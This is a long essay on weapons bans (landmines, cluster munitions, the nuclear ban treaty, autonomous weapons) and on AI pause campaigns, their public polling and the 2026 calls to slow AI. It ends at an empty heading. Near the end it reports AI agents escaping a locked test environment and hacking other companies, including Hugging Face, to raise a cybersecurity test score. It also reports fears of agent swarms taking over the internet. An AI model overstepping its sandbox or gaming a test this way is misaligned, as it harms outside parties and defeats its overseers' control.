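Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, and Ukraine has used cluster munitions. The United States then set aside its limits on exports. President Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine only two years after restoring the restrictions that President Trump had lifted. His officials still described landmines as a danger to civilians, but stressed that these mines stop working within about two weeks and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them in populated areas.

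Several members also left the treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in it.

Ukraine had also joined the landmine treaty, but a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

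About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, but most of them do not expect an invasion, so their membership is weaker evidence for the norm than it seems. Most of the governments with the strongest reasons to want mines chose to have them. Norway is an exception, though it had led the campaign against cluster munitions and had more of its reputation at stake.

The departing states gave six months' notice, explained themselves at length and promised to protect civilians. Finnemore and Sikkink proposed treating excuses as evidence of a norm. By that standard, the norm against mines still affects how these governments talk about them, even though it no longer stops them from acquiring any.

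### The nuclear ban since 2017

In October 2018 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that they would never join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and that it created no legal duties for them. Two years later, when the treaty was about to reach the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the United States asked governments to withdraw theirs. In the Belfer Center's *Superpower Norm Suppression*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons writes that the United States has regularly acted this way since the Cold War, usually to keep a new norm out of any treaty.

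The treaty entered into force in January 2021 despite the pressure. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

Membership of the nuclear ban treaty has not grown as the theory of norm cascades would suggest. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* listed 73 members in February 2025, five more than in December 2023. By the end of 2023 the treaty had passed the threshold of one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associated with tipping, but only two more states joined in the 21 months after February 2025. Dozens of the 122 states that adopted the treaty have yet to join, so the campaign still has sympathetic governments to recruit.

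There is some evidence that the major powers have changed what they say about nuclear weapons. In June 2022, members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". Five months later the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Campaigners see a connection, and there may be one, but Russia's threats over Ukraine could have prompted the G20 statement without the treaty. Russia accepted the statement, but in 2024 it widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

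Governments can also repeat such words for years without acting on them. Japan sponsors yearly UN resolutions on abolishing nuclear weapons but has not joined the treaty banning them. In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed Japan's latest resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), it was the 33rd year in a row that the Assembly had approved one. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

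### Investors and allies

Article 36 had expected the ban to affect the nuclear powers through banks and allied governments well before any state disarmed. In January 2018, six months after governments adopted the treaty, ABP, the main Dutch public pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. The Netherlands had not joined the treaty, so this is the kind of change the campaigners predicted. But in the same announcement ABP also said it would sell its tobacco shares, which suggests that it was reviewing its ethical rules generally.

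European regulators have treated the nuclear ban differently from earlier weapons bans. Since 2023, EU rules on sustainable finance have required large investors to report their holdings in makers of four kinds of "controversial weapons": antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. All EU members had joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and most had joined the treaties banning mines and cluster munitions, but few had joined the nuclear ban. This suggests that the stigma created by a ban is more likely to affect investment when investors' own governments have accepted the ban.

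The evidence from alliances mostly goes against the campaigners. Germany, which hosts American nuclear weapons, decided in 2022 to buy F-35 aircraft to carry them. Britain raised the cap on its warhead stockpile in 2021, and in 2025 announced that it would buy F-35s and take part in NATO's nuclear mission. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the nuclear ban treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third in 2025. Both governments lost interest as they grew more worried about Russia, so the war in Ukraine may have undone an early effect of the treaty.

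All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Forty-six countries attended as observers, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of financial help, but put off setting up an international trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land. They also called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI in command and early-warning systems.

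Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said the conference had already influenced two of the absent governments. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims that week. The timing gives her claim some support, but the victims had campaigned for help long before the treaty, and compensating them is much easier for a nuclear power than giving up a weapon.

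### Public support after hearing the government's case

The campaigners' argument relies on voters in democracies, so it matters how firmly those voters support the ban. Three political scientists tested this in August 2019 with the polling firm Dynata. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports the results for 1,219 Americans, and *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports those for 1,333 people in Japan.

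Everyone read a short description of the treaty. One group then said whether their country should join. Each of the other four groups first read a different message against joining. Three of the messages were arguments the participants' own governments had made: that the ban would weaken the protection that nuclear weapons provide, that it had no good way of checking compliance, and that it might damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The fourth used social pressure. Participants in Japan, for example, read that 74 per cent of respondents with similar answers opposed the treaty, a figure the researchers had made up and later corrected.

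Gibbons and Herzog reported in Almendron's *75 years after Hiroshima, here are 4 things to know* that 64.7 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to join the nuclear ban treaty when they were given no counter-argument. Support was as low as 45.5 per cent among those who had read a government argument against joining. In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis on the same data, found no serious errors and looked at men and women separately.

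| Message against joining | Change in American support (percentage points) | Among men | Among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has weak checks and enforcement | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| It weakens security | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| People like you oppose it | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| It may damage the NPT | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |

The two largest falls are well outside the margin of error of about nine points either way. The effect of the NPT argument is close to that margin and might be due to chance. The figures for men and women are even less certain, because each is based on only about 120 people per message.

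In Japan, 75 per cent of respondents who heard no counter-argument wanted to join, 17.7 per cent were opposed and the rest were undecided. After each of the four messages, support was between 72 and 75 per cent. With some 260 people in each group, the survey could have missed a fall of a few points, but it would very probably have detected one as large as those in the United States.

The American result counts against the stigma argument, because a single paragraph from the government lost the treaty almost three in ten of its supporters. However, the participants heard no reply from the campaigners, which they might hear in a real debate. The messages also had little effect on how Americans felt about nuclear weapons themselves, so they seem to have doubted this particular treaty while still disliking the weapons.

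The Japanese result is encouraging for campaigners, but it doesn't show that the treaty changed anyone's mind, because the Japanese public had already opposed nuclear weapons for decades after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The public's view also hasn't become policy. In a 2021 poll cited in APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*, 71 per cent of the public wanted Japan to join the treaty, but only 28 per cent of members of parliament did.

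The nuclear powers' refusal to join a ban can weaken support for it. Researchers asked people in the Netherlands when their country should join the ban, and the most popular answer was at the same time as the nuclear-armed states. These people may well accept the norm, but they do not want their country to act on it before the countries that have the weapons. Campaigners had planned for countries without the weapons to act first.

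### The route through the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many governments that opposed the ban said disarmament should proceed within the NPT, with the nuclear powers taking part. That approach has not done well either. The treaty's 191 members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) describes four weeks of argument between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it.

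Negotiators at the UN nuclear non-proliferation talks tried to save the document by removing passages that members objected to. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last draft no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme or called on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START. The members still did not adopt it. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that they remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

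These failures give little support to the argument, used in the survey experiments, that the ban would damage the NPT. The 2015 conference failed before the ban existed. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. So the ban probably did not cause the deadlock, though it has done nothing to end it.

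Taking part in disarmament talks does not oblige the nuclear powers to disarm any faster than staying away does. They belong to the NPT, attend its conferences and have a legal duty under it to negotiate on disarmament, yet in 2026 the United States and Russia had no treaty limiting their arsenals. The limited results of talks that included the nuclear powers weaken the case against a ban without them.

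### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that began campaigning in 2013, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

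Governments have discussed these weapons within the CCW since 2014. Its consensus rule gives every member a veto, so supporters of a ban have long known that Russia or the United States could stop them. In December 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) called a CCW review conference a missed opportunity. It was confident that states would find a path to binding rules the following year, but they did not find one.

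Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it passed another by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both, while the United States supported them but opposed a similar resolution in 2025. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

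The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The best opportunity came at the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference begin negotiating binding rules, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the effort fell short.

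After talks that ran through the final night, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The expert group doing this work will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross again regretted a missed opportunity.

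The major powers refused in different ways. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account based on reporting by The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day. Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also notes. American delegates resisted a commitment to binding rules, but diplomats credited them with seeking a text that everyone could accept.

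China said it was willing to accept a new protocol, though it may have to give up little by doing so. In a 2022 paper, it defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and a state can support a ban that uses this definition while still developing most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

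The campaign has clearly changed what governments say. Before the conference, government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. The campaign's effect on policy is harder to find. The Pentagon's rule that its autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" dates from 2012, before the campaign began, and does not require a person to approve each strike.

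Countries show little sign of restraint under military pressure, since those at war are among the fastest to develop autonomous weapons. Activists say drones have already attacked targets without human approval in a few cases.

### A treaty outside the consensus forum

Some observers and former military officials now want governments to prepare to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Supporters of a ban could then agree on a real prohibition without Russia's consent. They would lose the influence the current talks give them over Russian and American drafting, though that influence has achieved little so far.

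A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would start with weaker support than the landmine ban had. Britain, France and Germany joined that ban even though they had all produced landmines. Antena 3 reports that at Geneva in 2026 the same three countries, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Unless they changed their minds, most of the important manufacturers would be outside the treaty, as with the nuclear ban.

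A promise to keep a person in charge of drones would be easier to abandon in a war than the treaty banning landmines. Finland destroyed about a million landmines after joining that treaty, so when it changed its mind it had to make or buy new ones. A country breaking the promise about drones might need only to change their software, and its enemies would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

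## Do calls for an AI pause build public and political support?

The landmine campaigners could start with willing governments and leave the major powers for later. The Future of Life Institute could not do this in March 2023, because only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Its open letter had to address the companies likely to refuse, and if they refused, any success depended on how other readers reacted.

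### What the 2023 letter asked for

Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. The pause would have stopped only the largest training runs, which the institute suggested defining by the amount of computation they use. Companies could have kept selling their existing systems, and most AI research could have continued.

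The Future of Life Institute stressed how few companies would have to agree. It also believed that these companies would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in the terms Evangelista used for the disarmament talks of the 1950s. Tegmark still held this view six months later, when he told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". But if some companies preferred to go ahead, the situation was closer to a Deadlock, and promises from competitors would not have helped.

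Some people worried that other countries would catch up during a pause. The institute answered that six months was too short for that. But six months was also too short for much of what the pause was meant to achieve. The institute wanted governments to track large computing facilities, for example, and conceded that such measures would take longer. A pause long enough to put them in place would also have given rivals more time to catch up.

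### Why people signed a request they expected companies to refuse

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the first signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Hardly any of these signatories had much hope of a pause, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Some disliked the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter warned about, and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of large companies. But all of these signatories thought AI was developing too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public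 to take notice.

Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought companies had slowed down after the letter, though he admitted nobody could know how fast they would have gone without it. Perilli thought people with a chance to build the first human-level AI would not let a group of researchers get in the way.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more reliable, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". In the earlier formula, Kwon gave a positive value to *R*, the result of a refused call.

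The study is weak evidence. It was coursework that was not peer reviewed, and about three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution. The students asked their questions after the letter had become famous, when signatories could easily say they had wanted publicity. Because the study was designed to cover signatories, it provides little evidence about whether the small chance of a pause discouraged others from signing.

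### How much credit the letter deserves

The six-month pause letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released eight days before the date on the letter. Those products would have started an argument about AI even without the letter.

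Much happened over the following year. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it did not ask them to stop anything. Aguirre also lists President Biden's executive order on sharing safety test results, a British summit where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act.

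The letter had the least influence on the European law, which the European Commission had already proposed in April 2021. It may have helped bring about Biden's order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The letter's most direct influence was small. Within days of its publication, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used it to urge governments to implement the agency's ethical principles for AI faster.

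The letter's influence on public opinion is equally uncertain, because pollsters asked about a six-month pause only after the letter had proposed one. In YouGov's polls, 58 to 61% of Americans supported a pause and 19 to 23% opposed it. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question but said only that "some" had signed, and estimated that 51% were in favour and 25% against, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The number of signatories may have won over some of YouGov's respondents, although the two surveys also used different samples. Students at elite Chinese universities were less supportive of a pause than the Americans in either survey, according to a separate survey that the foundation published.

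### Advertising, and signatories who kept building

Critics complained that the letter advertised the products it warned about. Investors who read that AI may soon rival human abilities can infer that it may be worth a lot of money. The institute replied that systems really were becoming more powerful, but conceded that it might be wrong about how soon they would match people at almost any task. This is a reasonable defence of the warning, but the letter could still have been good publicity even if the warning was true. A year later Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in computing. The letter probably added little to that investment, since ChatGPT's popularity is enough to explain most of it.

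The list of signatories gave critics a stronger argument. Fortune reported that it included Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. His company kept releasing AI models, but the pause he had called for would not have applied to them because they were far less capable than GPT-4. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month and announced it in July. A pause would have held back OpenAI while he recruited staff and bought chips.

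Musk's signature doesn't show whether he sincerely supported a pause or wanted his rivals to stop so that he could catch up, because signing required no sacrifice in either case. Nor does the fact that he went on building settle the question. Someone who accepted the institute's argument about competition might have done the same, since stopping alone would only have left development to others. A promise to keep xAI below the level of GPT-4 for six months would have been somewhat better evidence of sincerity, though a new company would have had little to lose by making it.

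### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a second, more sweeping call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

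More than 700 people had signed by the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later put the number at over 50,000. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Beatrice Fihn, who had led ICAN when the nuclear ban treaty was adopted, also signed.

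The coalition was broad partly because the statement specified so little. The 2023 letter named a length of time and a model, so anyone could tell whether a company had complied. The 2025 statement leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Other signatories may have wanted superintelligence never to be built, and the signatories might disagree once a government tried to turn the statement into law.

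By this time the organisers were looking to governments more than to companies. Aguirre called for engagement with the United States, China and other countries and suggested a future treaty, according to The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban*. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% is the better measure of support for the statement, because the 95% also includes people who want light regulation or have no opinion.

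The institute worked on smaller measures while also demanding a prohibition, although sceptics worry that sweeping demands crowd out modest ones. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal safety rules. In March it announced a partnership with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, which included a form for reporting harm from AI systems.

The idea of a ban also reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill against developing superintelligence (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). That is more political support than the 2023 letter's pause had in Washington, but it can't all be attributed to the 2025 statement, because current and former Anthropic employees were also giving warnings at about the same time.

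### How many Americans want a pause?

In American polls since October 2025, between just under half and about four in five respondents have supported slowing or stopping AI development. The highest figure comes from a survey of 1,001 registered voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The lowest comes from a survey of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First for Politico. A survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, summarised in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), falls in between. Much of the difference comes from the choices respondents were given.

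| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 (Hardin) | Whether superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable | 64% said it should |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Politico, September 2026 (The Blaze) | Pause AI development to mitigate risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% did not know |
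| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slowly |

The Fox result is weak evidence of support for a pause, because hardly anybody is against being careful. When people could choose between pausing, continuing and "don't know", support fell to just below half, still well ahead of opposition. Support was 58% on the left and 44% on the right.

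A complete halt is much less popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, also from September 2026, in which very few wanted to stop AI altogether and most wanted to slow it down. A pollster had earlier told Time that people overwhelmingly chose development "with guardrails" when it was offered as a third option between racing and stopping. A campaign for a pause therefore has to compete with milder measures that many of its supporters prefer.

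Asking people whether they agree with a statement can make support look higher. In the 2023 AIMS survey of American attitudes to AI, 48.9% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, but *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 71.3% agreed with the sentence "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development". Taken at face value, these answers mean that at least 22% supported campaigns to slow AI development without saying it was too fast. Some may have wanted to be cautious, but people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

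### Has support grown since 2023?

The share of people who say AI is moving too fast was 48.9% in the 2023 AIMS survey and 64% in the AP-NORC poll, but most of this rise disappears if we leave out people who were not sure. In the AIMS survey, 18.6% said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Without the unsure, the AIMS figure is 60% (48.9 out of 81.4).

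Support for a pause has not clearly grown. In the 2023 surveys, between 51 and 61% of people supported a pause and between 19 and 25% opposed it. In the 2026 Politico poll, 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed it. The questions differed, since those in 2023 were about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI and the 2026 question gave no end date. Still, if repeated calls had greatly increased support, these figures would probably show some sign of it.

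The letter probably drew on support that already existed. In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Few of those voters are likely to have studied the letter, and they may have been reacting to the technology, news coverage or a general distrust of technology companies. In the same poll, 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

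Worry about AI has grown more clearly than support for stopping it. Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up seven points in two years. But the public's main worries differ from those of the organisers of the 2025 statement. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October 2026 survey in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, 65% a high risk of many lost jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. A government could respond to the first two worries with better computer security and help for displaced workers, without changing the pace of AI development.

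### From opinion to votes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is hopeful about an international moratorium, concedes that growing public concern does not necessarily change policy. One reason is that neither major American party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Someone who wants a pause may have no candidate who supports one, or may care more about prices or health care.

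Public disapproval of the president's policy does not guarantee that he will change it. Trump opposed a slowdown although 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Some of that disapproval probably reflects general opinions of Trump, so he may have had little to gain from changing his policy.

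AI has had more influence on elections through its data centres. They were a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, and about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones. Local opposition to a data centre can delay an AI company without a treaty and without the company changing its mind. But residents often have other reasons to object, such as noise and electricity use, so their opposition is weak evidence that calls for a pause have persuaded them.

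### What if China carries on?

Most pause campaigners do not want the United States to stop alone. The activist group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign, according to *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Poll questions about a "pause" usually omit this condition. Some people who say yes may be imagining that every country would stop, while others may say no because they assume that only their own would.

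Americans care about staying ahead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked 2,000 of them to rate the importance of American leadership in AI out of 10, and 72% gave it at least 6. In the CBS poll, most people thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted development to slow down. These wishes would be compatible if both countries slowed down, but people would have to choose between them if China refused.

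Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm found something similar in March 2025, when most voters also supported slowing China's progress.

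The conservative America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, though two-thirds still did not choose that option. Part of the rise may have come from people guessing the pollster's purpose, because they answered the same question twice.

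These polls would have been better designed if they had randomly assigned people to different versions of the question, as the nuclear ban experiments did. They also presented China as a competitor without saying that it had refused a request to stop. Regulation is milder than a pause, and voters who would accept some risk of losing the lead might oppose stopping while China continued.

One reason to expect a Chinese refusal to have only a modest effect is that 74% of Americans in the New Majority poll already did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. A refusal would not surprise them, and those who support a pause presumably do so despite their distrust. Undecided voters are more likely to be swayed, especially if their own government says the refusal settles the matter.

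### Do radical demands help moderate groups?

A campaign that fails to win support for a pause could still make smaller measures, such as safety audits, look reasonable. The nuclear freeze campaign may have had this "radical flank effect". Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, they described a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group in the same movement, whose methods and aims they varied.

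People supported a moderate group more when another group used radical methods, such as destroying property. The same moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so people identified with them more. But radical aims alone, such as sweeping change pursued peacefully, did little to increase support for the moderates.

These results count against the idea that calls for a pause make milder rules more popular. The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement made radical demands using one of the mildest methods, collecting signatures. The results suggest that blocking the doors of an AI company is more likely to help moderates than having physicists and retired admirals sign a statement.

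However, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments and found that people were less willing to support a movement when its protesters behaved in extreme ways. A group that uses disruptive methods may therefore lose support even as it helps its more moderate allies.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after a week of motorway protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers could not control who heard about the protests, so something else may have caused both changes.

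These findings may not carry over well to AI. Most people in Britain and the United States knew what the climate movement was and roughly what its moderates wanted. Fewer people could name an organisation that campaigns about AI, so the public may have no moderate group in mind to compare with the radical one. The experiments also measured support for groups, but a legislator deciding whether to require audits may care more about the cost to companies in their state.

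AI companies may also be among the moderates who benefit. OpenAI has called for regulation, but Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, told Vox that its proposals covered only future or very powerful models, leaving out what it already sold. According to the Vox article, companies also backed some rules to head off stronger ones. A company's own proposal could look like a sensible compromise next to a demand for prohibition, and a politician could support it and claim to have answered the public's concern.

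## What happened when Washington and Beijing refused the 2026 calls to slow AI

In 2026 employees and heads of AI companies asked governments to help them slow down, three years after outsiders had asked the companies to stop. Neither Washington nor Beijing agreed to a slowdown.

Their requests followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

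### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted help building the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

They addressed only the US government, asking it to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they set no deadline. They said competitive pressure was too strong for any company or country to slow down alone.

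The open letter's organisers wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause and did not spell out the risk of extinction. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this careful wording attracted signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the organisers had played down the danger.

In their comments, the signatories seem more hopeful than confident. Micah Carroll of OpenAI asked why people would not at least try to have the option of an internationally coordinated slowdown. Another OpenAI employee said the letter was the first thing to give them hope that coordination was possible. In the comments Zvi collected, no one treats a refusal as useful.

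OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. But by one count, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day.

The employees did not mention the Hugging Face attack. Gathering so many signatures at rival companies probably took more than a week, so they may have begun before they heard about it.

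### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to slow how quickly they improved their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had given them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

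Amodei thought the earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. He did not want companies to stop training models, and he proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
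2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need the US government's help, since competitors that agree to hold back may break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

The third step had four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that Amodei compared one level, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considered it at the very edge of what was possible.

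Amodei did not expect Beijing to accept everything. The day after the essay appeared, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. He seems to have been more hopeful about Washington, whose help his second step required. Some observers were hopeful too. Hanania wrote in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that it would be surprising if no slowdown followed.

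Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own 2023 warning (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

These replies committed Altman and Musk to much less than Amodei's plan would have. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed all of it. Altman adopted the step that did not require OpenAI to slow down, and Musk promised nothing. Neither named a condition under which he would accept a limit, so nobody could have held them to a slowdown if Washington had agreed.

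### How Washington refused

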